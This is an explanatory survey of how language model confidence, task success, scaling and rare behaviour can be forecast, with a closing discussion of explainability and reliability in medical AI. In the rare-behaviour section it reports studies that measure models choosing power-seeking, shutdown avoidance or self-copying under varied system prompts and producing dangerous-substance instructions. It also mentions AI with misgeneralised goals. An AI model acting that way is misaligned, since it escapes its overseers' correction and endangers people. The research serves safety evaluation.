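Researchers can get a language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to tokens, or they can prompt the model to state its confidence as a number. Companies often don't release token probabilities, so researchers who compare commercial models usually rely on stated confidence.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Some questions involved picturing moving objects or doing arithmetic in several steps. Others asked for the exact word at some point in a famous book, or for things a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. With four options, someone who guesses at random and honestly states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro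 Preview did best, at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, got a Brier score of 0.105 for predicting whether their own answers were right, about the same as the best models. The volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, against 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Forecasting those averages for every question would have scored about 0.21 for the volunteer and 0.14 for Gemini. The volunteer's case-by-case confidence therefore halved the baseline score, while Gemini's cut it by a little over a quarter. This is one person on one set of questions, but it shows that a Brier score alone can hide differences in how well people and models predict which of their answers are right.

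More recent models can still be very overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering by AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol was at least 90% confident in 123 answers. Its average confidence in them was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. When the evidence was harder to find, 118 answers were still in this top confidence band and only five were in the two bands below. Even after recalibration, confidence that hardly varies does little to help a user decide which answers to check. Claude Fable 5's answers were spread more widely across the bands.

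High confidence predicted success better in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which asked models to fill gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13. At the highest confidence level, the error was only 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.05 for Claude, but still 0.12 for Gemini. Claude was right only 41% of the time overall, so a model can be fairly well calibrated without being very accurate.

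### Forecasts about unsolved mathematics

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a model's confidence on problems with no known answer. In August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each. The model then worked on them until 1 September. The researchers excluded problems that someone had already solved or that had faulty wording, which left 87. The model solved nine of these, with proofs checked in the formal language Lean.

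| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.53 | 5% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.62 | 5% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.72 | 18% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.83 | 38% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.90 | 0% |

The forecasts implied about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine. The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 0.5 for every problem and far worse than the 0.09 from forecasting the true success rate. But the AUROC was 0.714, so the forecasts gave some indication of which problems the model was more likely to solve. It solved four of the 17 problems with a forecast of at least 0.75 (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with limited computing time would have benefited from trying the problems with the highest forecasts first.

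With only nine successes, the AUROC is imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.5 to 0.9, and the true uncertainty is larger because some of the problems had related proofs. The way the model chose the problems probably also inflated the overconfidence, because a search for problems that look solvable will turn up many that are harder than they look. Khaitan and colleagues report that high forecasts often rested on a plausible reduction of the problem to a simpler one, which then turned out to be the hard part.

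### Forecasts before and during a task

A forecast made before an attempt is more useful than one made afterwards, because it can prevent a damaging failure. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), models estimated their probability of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, though most models' estimates separated the tasks they solved from those they failed better than chance.

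A second experiment added financial stakes to the forecasts. A model was offered nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 if it accepted and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. Accepting a contract with a success probability p therefore earned an average of 2p − 1 dollars, so a model should accept only when p is above one half. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even, while one that predicted every outcome correctly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

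Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts nearly as often as before and earned about nothing. Sonnet had become more cautious in general, but its AUROC didn't improve, so it was no better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates, which suggests the poor results came from the estimates.

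The models' forecasts did not reliably improve as they worked through a long task either. Ten models worked on 499 software repairs and estimated their chance of success again after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Their confidence rose quickly on repairs they would complete, but it also rose slowly on repairs they would fail. The AUROC was significantly higher after the work than after the first step for only four of the ten models. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these findings may not hold for the models of late 2026.

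Models also have trouble predicting other facts about their own responses. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked models whether they would find a question difficult, whether they would refuse to answer, and which associations they would produce. The models generally did poorly, and larger or more capable ones were not consistently better.

### How an assessor learns

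To train an assessor for a language model, researchers run the model on thousands of questions with known answers and mark each response right or wrong. They turn each question into a list of numbers and train the assessor, usually a much simpler program than the model, to predict the mark from those numbers. They then test the assessor on questions left out of its training.

An assessor of this type can make its forecast before the model runs. This avoids generating answers that would probably be wrong, and it means persuasive text in the model's output can't influence the forecast. The assessor can also use information that the model never receives. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou et al.) gives the example of whether more powerful systems fail on similar tasks.

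*PredictaBoard* provides a common test for assessors. It contains the question-by-question results of 41 language models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and of 38 of those models on 5,761 questions from a different collection. Assessors may not use a model's answer, but they may use its internal activations while it reads the question. As a starting point, *PredictaBoard* trains 12 simple assessors for each model by combining four ways of turning text into numbers with three standard learning methods, which gives 492 model-assessor pairs.

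Most pairs performed about as well as a random or constant forecast, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. No text representation was consistently best. The assessors generally did worse on the unfamiliar collection.

*PredictaBoard* ranks each pair by the share of cases it can accept while keeping errors below a limit. With a 5% limit, Version 2 of the X-ray network would score 80%, because it can accept 80 of 100 patients, and Version 1 would score zero. Under this measure, a model that always fails can't win just because its failures are easy to predict. The best language model in the test was right about 75% of the time, and the leading pairs could accept a good share of questions with a 20% error limit. That share dropped sharply with a 10% limit, and it was close to zero for every pair with limits stricter than 5%. These simple assessors would therefore be of little use in a hospital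 that could tolerate only one mistake in a hundred.

### Levels of demand

A better description of each question can make a simple assessor much more effective. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) provides 18 scoring guides. Each is used to rate one kind of demand a question makes, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or attention to detail, from level 0 to level 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 can meet a level 3 demand, and each further level divides that share by ten.

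Two of the scales measure things that make a question harder without requiring more skill. One measures how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised common ones. The other measures volume. If a model gets each of ten additions right 95% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time, although no single addition is hard. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

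The researchers used GPT-4o to apply the guides to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which they call the ADeLe battery. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of human raters on a sample. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions and trained an assessor for each model, using only the 19 numbers. Each assessor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

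The scales also give a rough idea of why a model will succeed or fail. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right. One small DeepSeek model had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on the scales for three kinds of reasoning. It solved 90.5% of the problems in a school mathematics benchmark, where typical demands on those scales were 2 or lower. It solved 13.3% of the problems in an Olympiad benchmark, where typical demands were around 4 or 5.

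The table compares this assessor with one that used general-purpose numerical summaries of the words in each question, and with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question. The figures come from the study's 2025 preprint and are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| Assessor | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | ECE, familiar tasks | ECE, new tasks |
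|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of demand | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| Word summaries | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.032 | 0.047 |

On entire benchmarks it had not seen, the demand-based assessor's AUROC fell to 0.75 and its ECE rose to 0.04, while the other two assessors got much worse. Once the questions were rated, training it took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned assessor.

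These results are strong, but they don't show that an assessor can pick out the mistakes within a set of similar questions. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27% on one of the chemistry benchmarks to almost 99% on simple date arithmetic. An assessor can get a high AUROC on such a mixture by recognising which questions are hard in general. Suppose a model gets nine of ten easy questions right and one of ten hard ones. An assessor that predicts a 0.9 chance of success for every easy question and 0.1 for every hard one has an AUROC of 0.90 on all 20, but only 0.5 on the easy ones alone. *PredictaBoard*'s assessors worked within a single exam, which may partly explain why their scores were so much lower. If a hospital's X-rays all look much alike, predicting errors on them is probably closer to this harder task of telling similar cases apart.

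### Forecasts for coding agents

The difference between hard tasks and bad attempts matters especially for software agents, which may work for hours and can start again. Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried (2026), in *Agent psychometrics*, forecast success on tasks that no agent has tried. Their method extends item response theory, which testing organisations use for human exams. In its simplest form, the theory gives the probability of success as

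P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The standard theory estimates a task's difficulty from past results on that same task, so it can't estimate the difficulty of a new one. Ge and colleagues instead have language models extract features from the problem statement, the existing code, the tests and the known solution, and estimate the difficulty from those. They split an agent's ability into a part for its language model and a part for the scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and edit files. A user with a new problem would have no known solution, so forecasts that rely on one are better suited to benchmark designers.

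Such a forecast can help a company decide whether to give a task to an agent, but it can't show whether an attempt already under way has gone wrong. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) studies this using 147,002 recorded attempts by coding agents to fix software problems. It examines the early part of each attempt at fixed points and measures separately how well predictions distinguish between different tasks and between attempts at the same task. Only the second ability can justify restarting, because if every attempt at a task has the same poor prospects, a fresh start uses more computation without improving the chance of success.

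### People's forecasts of a model's mistakes

According to *PredictaBoard*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Lexin Zhou and colleagues found that people's predictions of a model's success became unreliable as models became more capable, and that success on difficult questions did not guarantee success on easy ones in the same domain. People often assume it does by analogy with humans, since someone who can solve an Olympiad problem can almost certainly add two numbers. *PredictaBoard* also cites a public forecasting game by Nicholas Carlini, in which players predicting whether GPT-4 would solve a task did only marginally better than guessing.

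In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people seeing what a model got right or wrong and judging where else it would succeed. The judgements were consistent enough for a program to learn to predict them, but the models did not always succeed where people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions that people chose to give them.

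This can happen even though the more capable model is right more often overall. Suppose a weak model can do 60 of 100 jobs, and people who have seen its obvious blunders give it only 50, all of which it can do. A more capable model can do 80, but people are so impressed by its answers that they give it all 100. The more capable model then makes 20 mistakes in use, while the weak one makes none.

GPT-4's successors make far fewer mistakes on the same questions, but that doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier to foresee, and users have fewer chances to learn where they occur. Explanations don't necessarily help people spot mistakes either. Steyvers and colleagues found in a 2025 study, which *PredictaBoard* also cites, that people who read a language model's explanation of a statement could not reliably judge whether the statement was correct, even when the model's token probabilities were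 well calibrated. The explanations did not convey the useful information about the risk of error that those probabilities contained.

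## How well can behaviour be predicted in new conditions and in future models?

An assessor learns to forecast a model's mistakes from that model's past results. A developer deciding whether to train a larger model has no results from it yet, and a hospital that moves a system to a new group of patients has none for those patients. Even if the model and its users stay the same, a test of 1,000 requests will probably miss behaviour that appears once in a million requests.

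### Fitting a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small models and use to forecast how a larger one will perform. They usually forecast the loss, which is the average of −log p over text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 3.6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3%, and a loss of 2.2 to about 11%.

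*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an online tool for exploring such fits, uses the formula

L(C) = E + A × (C / 10^18)^(−α)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training (FLOPs). E is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, A is the height above the floor at 10^18 operations, and α sets how quickly the loss falls.

Suppose a developer trains models with 10^18, 10^20 and 10^22 operations and measures losses of 3.6, 2.8 and 2.4. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.8 and the second by 0.4. Under the formula, each further hundredfold increase brings half the previous gain, so the forecast for 10^24 operations is 2.2, and with more compute the loss approaches a floor of 2.0. If an error of just 0.05 had made the middle loss 2.85, the forecast would be 2.13 and the floor about 1.7.

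A second formula, which *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes as the most widely used, separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

With it, a developer can compare a larger model with a smaller one that reads more text.

Forecasts of loss can be very accurate. According to Marin's model page *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the team recorded a forecast before training the largest model in the open Delphi family. That model has 25 billion parameters and took 10^23 operations to train. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and was based on runs that used 300 times less compute than the large run.

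Such a forecast assumes that the developer trains the large model with the same recipe as the small ones. The Delphi tool fits a separate curve for each mixture of training text and each learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training). A developer who changes the recipe when moving to larger models needs to fit a new curve.

### From loss to task scores

Most users care whether a model will solve their problems, which is harder to forecast than its loss. The loss is averaged over a huge number of tokens, so it reflects every small improvement, while a task score changes only when a wrong answer becomes right. Marin reports that Delphi models trained with less than about 10^21 operations score near chance on standard tasks, even while the probabilities they give to the right answers improve smoothly.

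Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with the same probability, and only a fully correct solution counts.

| Accuracy on each step | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

The number of problems solved barely changes between the first two rows, then rises rapidly. A developer can calculate when that rise will come by tracking accuracy on single steps, which improves steadily throughout.

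### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. If that holds for dangerous abilities, a developer may discover one only after training the model that has it.

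Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. All-or-nothing scores can make a smooth improvement look sudden, as in the ten-step problem. When they plotted continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth. They also acknowledged that some jumps might be real, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes.

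*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) gives a clear case of the first kind. Nineteen models answered Korean questions that required several steps of reasoning. Scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10^25 training operations, then rose sharply. The researchers fitted a straight-line trend to all but the best five models and used it to predict those five models' accuracy at each step. The predictions were accurate for every step but the last. In one part of the test, the last step was a simple division, which smaller models can also do, so the prediction more likely failed because errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

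The choice of metric doesn't explain every jump, however. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams, one English and one Chinese, with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. Both measures are continuous, yet both began to improve only once a model's pretraining loss fell below a threshold. Developers can predict when a future model will reach a given loss, but they can't locate the threshold using models that are still above it. Loss also doesn't always predict ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do after a distribution shift.

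Luck in training is another source of jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of small models on addition, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples, and then tested them on longer sums than those in training. At many model sizes, the copies fell into two clusters, one good and one poor. A series of ever larger models may therefore stay in one cluster and appear to improve smoothly, or switch from the poor cluster to the good one and appear to make a breakthrough. If large language models behave the same way, a developer who can afford only one big run could at best forecast the odds of it landing in each cluster.

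### Task forecasts checked against results

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that performance on 18 of them (39%) followed a simple trend as pretraining loss fell. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to extrapolate.

They also found that details of the set-up could change the result. On one question-answering task, models trained on RedPajama, a collection of web text, seemed to improve faster than models trained on another collection, C4, when loss was measured on C4. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the order reversed. A commonsense quiz gave an erratic curve in one laboratory's data and a clean one in another's, where the questions had a different number of answer choices.

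Researchers at Apple reached a more hopeful conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted accuracy Q directly to compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

If each hundredfold increase in compute halves −log Q, where Q is accuracy, then accuracy rises from 25% to 50% and then to 71%. The formula was fitted to smaller models and tested on models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, with errors ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

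These results conflict less than they appear to. For this formula, Krajewski and colleagues used only models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, and they fitted the curve only to those that scored at least five points above chance. Their formula works for fairly short extrapolations once a trend has appeared. It can't predict scores on a task where every model researchers can afford to train still scores zero.

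van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get a trend from such models by giving them part of the answer. In one version the model sees the first part of a worked solution, in another it sees the whole solution with some words hidden, and in a third a stronger model that has the solution helps to choose each token. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help H, even for models that score almost nothing alone. The researchers fit one S-shaped curve to compute and help together. At its core is

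σ(β₁ log C + β₂ H + β₃), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and other parameters set the lowest and highest possible scores. In this formula, help and compute can stand in for each other. If a certain amount of help is worth a thousandfold increase in compute, a small model's score with that help indicates what a model with a thousand times the compute will score without any. To forecast a large model's ordinary score, the researchers set H to zero.

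They tested this on Delphi models and GSM8K, where the largest model scored 25.9%. A hinted law, which used the stronger model's help, came within 3 points of that score when fitted to models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's compute. A standard law fitted to the same models missed by 13 points, and it still missed by 12 when the fit included models with a tenth of the compute. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, a standard law fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted a score of almost 100% on a mathematics competition for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

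The main comparison somewhat favours the new method because it left out families in which every model scored above zero without help, where a standard law has the most usable data. Delphi was the only family designed for studying scale. Chance differences between training runs mattered here too, as the average error on Delphi was 10.2 points with a single training run at most sizes, but 3.3 when the researchers averaged several runs. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every problem, so it cannot be used on problems nobody has solved. All these task forecasts were for models that already existed. This is an easier test than Marin's forecast of loss, because researchers who know the outcome can keep adjusting a formula until it fits.

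Prediction is also harder because developers train models further after pretraining, on instructions, reasoning problems and human preferences, and their methods keep improving. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimated a ceiling instead of an average. They defined the ceiling as the score that 98% of finished models with a given amount of pretraining compute don't exceed. They sorted thousands of open models into four periods by date, fitted the ceiling to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. It stayed fairly stable on four of six benchmarks, including tests of science and general knowledge. On hard mathematics it kept rising, so a ceiling fitted to older models was too low for newer ones. They checked only amounts of compute that the earlier models had covered, and they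 warn that a new kind of training recipe could raise the ceiling on any task.

### Decisions after a change of conditions

A scaling law forecasts an average score on a fixed test. A hospital may need to know instead which treatment a system will recommend once its patients change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* works out when past behaviour alone makes an AI weakly predictable in new conditions (at least one decision can be ruled out) or strongly predictable (only one remains). It makes these assumptions:

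- The AI acts as if it had a world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what.
- The AI is grounded, meaning that its world model gives the true probabilities for the results of every decision in the original conditions.
- It picks the decision with the highest expected benefit according to that model, and the observer can measure the same benefit.
- The observer has data on what followed each possible decision.

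In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone normal blood pressure. The patients can be grouped into five equally common types, two of which already had normal blood pressure. The hospital has seen how both treatments work for those two types, but it has never seen the other three with normal blood pressure. The AI might use either of two assumptions about those three types.

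| Types of patient who would recover with normal blood pressure | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| The two types already observed | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| The other three, under the first world model | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| The other three, under the second world model | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All five, under the first world model | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| All five, under the second world model | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

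Both world models fit everything the hospital has observed, but an AI with the first would choose B and an AI with the second would choose A. Because the missing facts concern a situation that has never occurred, more data of the same kind would not show which option the AI would choose, so the AI is not even weakly predictable.

To rule out A, the hospital has to show that B would win even if every unobserved patient recovered with A and failed to recover with B. In this simple case the condition is

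P(normal pressure and recovery, with B) + P(normal pressure and no recovery, with A) > 1

In the example the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, well below 1. Suppose instead that 90% of patients already had normal blood pressure, that 80% of all patients had normal pressure and recovered with B, and that 50% had normal pressure and failed to recover with A. The sum would be 1.3, and the hospital could be sure that the AI would not choose A. Because there are only two treatments, the AI would have to choose B, so it would be strongly predictable as well. An observer can therefore predict the most about behaviour in new conditions that were already common in the old ones.

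If the AI learns only that something about the patients has changed, but not how, its earlier behaviour does not rule out any decision. Data on the new patients and records from several earlier settings can help.

The assumptions can be loosened, but this weakens the predictions. If the AI's beliefs about the original conditions are only roughly right, the observer can rule out less. If the AI has learned a goal that only resembled the intended one during training, and the observer can't say how closely, the observer again can't rule out anything from past behaviour. This limit is serious because evaluators of advanced models worry about this very case.

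However, the theorems concern the worst case, since they treat every world model that fits the data as equally possible, while training may favour some over others. They also apply only to an observer who sees the AI's behaviour but not its internals. The paper concludes that designing or inferring an AI's world model matters for safety. An interpretability tool that could distinguish the first world model from the second would show what the AI will do for the new patients, but the evidence on such tools gives little reason to expect one this capable soon.

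### Rare behaviour among many queries

A model that behaves well in a test may behave badly in use, even with the same kinds of users and requests, because it receives many more requests in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, applies extreme-value theory to this problem. This branch of statistics deals with the largest values in large samples, and engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a much shorter record.

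Most harmful requests to a well-trained model get a refusal, which on its own says little about how close the model came to complying. The researchers therefore measured each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model produces the harmful behaviour when it answers that query. They converted p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

and ranked the test queries by it. For many kinds of random quantity, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line once the score is high enough. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

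If p is the worst query's elicitation probability, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose p is 10^−8 for the worst query in 100 and 10^−4 for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10^−2 for the worst query in 10,000 and 10^−1 for the worst in 100,000. A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong, but a deployment with 100,000 queries would contain one that elicits the behaviour one time in ten.

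Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for up to 90,000 queries, or 500,000 for the combined risk, and compared the forecasts with the actual results. They also gave a model up to 90,000 different system prompts (standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular use) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest scores.

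| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances: share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Dangerous substances: chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: probability for the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
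| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts that cause one | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but most of the probabilities in that row were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Developers can use the method to see that a problem is likely to appear at a larger scale, but it is not accurate enough to certify that a risk is below one in a million.

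For most of the tests on dangerous substances, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, because sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken too much computation. A model can word the same instructions in many other ways, so the true risk may be higher. In a smaller test with sampled answers, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

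In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from an unsafe version of it, whose activations they had altered to make such answers more likely. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each is a thousand times less likely under the original, the estimate for the original is 0.01%. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's parameters and a reliable judge of harm, and they tested it on fairly small models that don't write out their reasoning first.

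Their results also show that a forecast for a single query can fail when the query is reworded. When another model reworded harmful requests without trying to trick the model being tested, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. Forecasts for whole collections of queries did better. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests accurately predicted the worst risks among the other 70%. But the researchers split the requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups, which makes this an easy test of how the method handles new requests.

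Both studies assume that future queries will be more numerous than the test queries but otherwise similar, much as conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the calibration data. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this assumption fails, and the largest deployment they simulated was at most a thousand times the size of the test, far smaller than the billions of queries a popular model receives. The assumption would fail if attackers learned from each refusal or if a new trick spread online. A developer can refit the line to recent queries, but may learn of a new trick only after the model has given a harmful answer.

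## Does being explainable or predictable make a network reliable or safe?

One invented example of an explainable program that often fails is enough to show that explainability doesn't guarantee reliability. The rest of the question depends on how people find out that a network is reliable, and philosophers, doctors and engineers disagree about that.

### Four invented systems

Suppose a hospital tries four pneumonia programs on the same 10,000 patients, who are representative of the people it treats.

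| Program | Can people understand its answers? | Can people foresee its mistakes? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever rule: pneumonia if the temperature is above 38 °C | Yes | Only by diagnosing the patient themselves | 4,000 wrong |
| Swapped network: an installation fault reverses both of its answers | No, apart from the fault | Yes, it is always wrong | 10,000 wrong |
| False-alarm network | No | No | 10 wrong, all healthy patients who get a second look |
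| Fatal-error network | No | No | 10 wrong, all patients who die of untreated pneumonia |

Anyone with a thermometer can understand the fever rule and predict its output, but the rule is wrong in 40% of cases. A program can therefore be explainable and predictable without being reliable. Readable programs can also be accurate. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) cites a readable model for predicting strokes that matched the most accurate machine-learning algorithms. Being able to read the fever rule is also useful, because a doctor can see that it ignores the lungs and reject it without testing it.

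The swapped network has the best possible score under Zhou and colleagues' formula for predictability, yet its answers send every pneumonia patient home. A network can therefore be predictable and still be unreliable and dangerous. But if staff know about the fault and reverse each answer, they get a correct diagnosis every time, which makes the hospital safer even though the network hasn't changed.

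The false-alarm network is reliable although nobody can explain its answers, so explainability isn't necessary for reliability. High reliability does bring one kind of predictability, because a forecaster who expects every diagnosis to be right will rarely be wrong, but the forecaster still can't say which ten patients will get a false alarm. The example assumes that the 10,000 patients are representative, and the hospital may need to know something about the network to judge whether they are.

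The fatal-error network has the same success rate as the false-alarm network, so a high success rate doesn't make a network safe. Reliability still contributes to safety. If the developers halved the number of errors the fatal-error network makes, and the remaining errors were also fatal, five patients would die instead of ten.

These examples show that being explainable or predictable doesn't guarantee that a network is reliable or safe. They don't settle whether, in practice, people need explanations or forecasts to make a network reliable or to find out that it is.

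### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued from such cases that opaque networks used in medicine should be judged by careful testing, as drugs are. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View. On the rival Explanation View, a doctor is justified in using an opaque network's output only if the doctor has an explanation of why the network produced it.

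London also argues that a good explanation can do harm when it replaces a test. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London argues that always preferring a simpler model to a more accurate one means accepting missed diagnoses in exchange for an explanation that may be wrong.

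London's argument is strongest where knowledge of causes is incomplete. London accepts that explanations matter in structural engineering, because engineers understand the forces on a bridge well enough to explain why it will stand. London also asks for extensive testing. Regulators would limit each network to the specific tasks it had passed tests for, researchers would compare it with ordinary care in trials, and hospitals would keep auditing it.

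Cinà and colleagues think the comparison with drugs is misguided. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, for example, because the operator has to understand how the machine can fail. A network's test results are also less likely than a drug's to hold in other hospitals. A pill contains the same molecule everywhere, and human bodies work in much the same way, but a network may depend on a printed label that disappears when the hospital buys a new machine.

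Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a related case against explanations in 2021. According to Holm, they object that a heat map shows where a network found something important but not what it found there. Doctors tend to assume it found whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues think explanation methods are useful for developing networks, but they would justify using a network's output by validating the network "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible".

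Cinà and colleagues reply that the gap mainly affects images, in which a single pixel means nothing. If the explanation for a prediction from health records is the patient's glucose level, a doctor understands it and can judge whether it makes sense. Holm adds that simplified explanations can still be genuine, as with the ideal gas law, which physicists use although no real gas obeys it exactly. But physicists know roughly when the gas law stops working, and doctors have no such guide for a heat map. Holm accepts that explanation methods still have to reach the standard of tested scientific models, so the objection still applies to a radiologist reading a heat map.

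### Trust in an opaque process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explain why a doctor may believe an opaque program at all. In their example, a program calculates doses of chemotherapy. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing a dose if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They draw on four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable:

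- Verification and validation compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis checks whether a result reflects the model's core features or is an artefact of how someone built it.
- A history of implementations records where similar programs have succeeded and failed.
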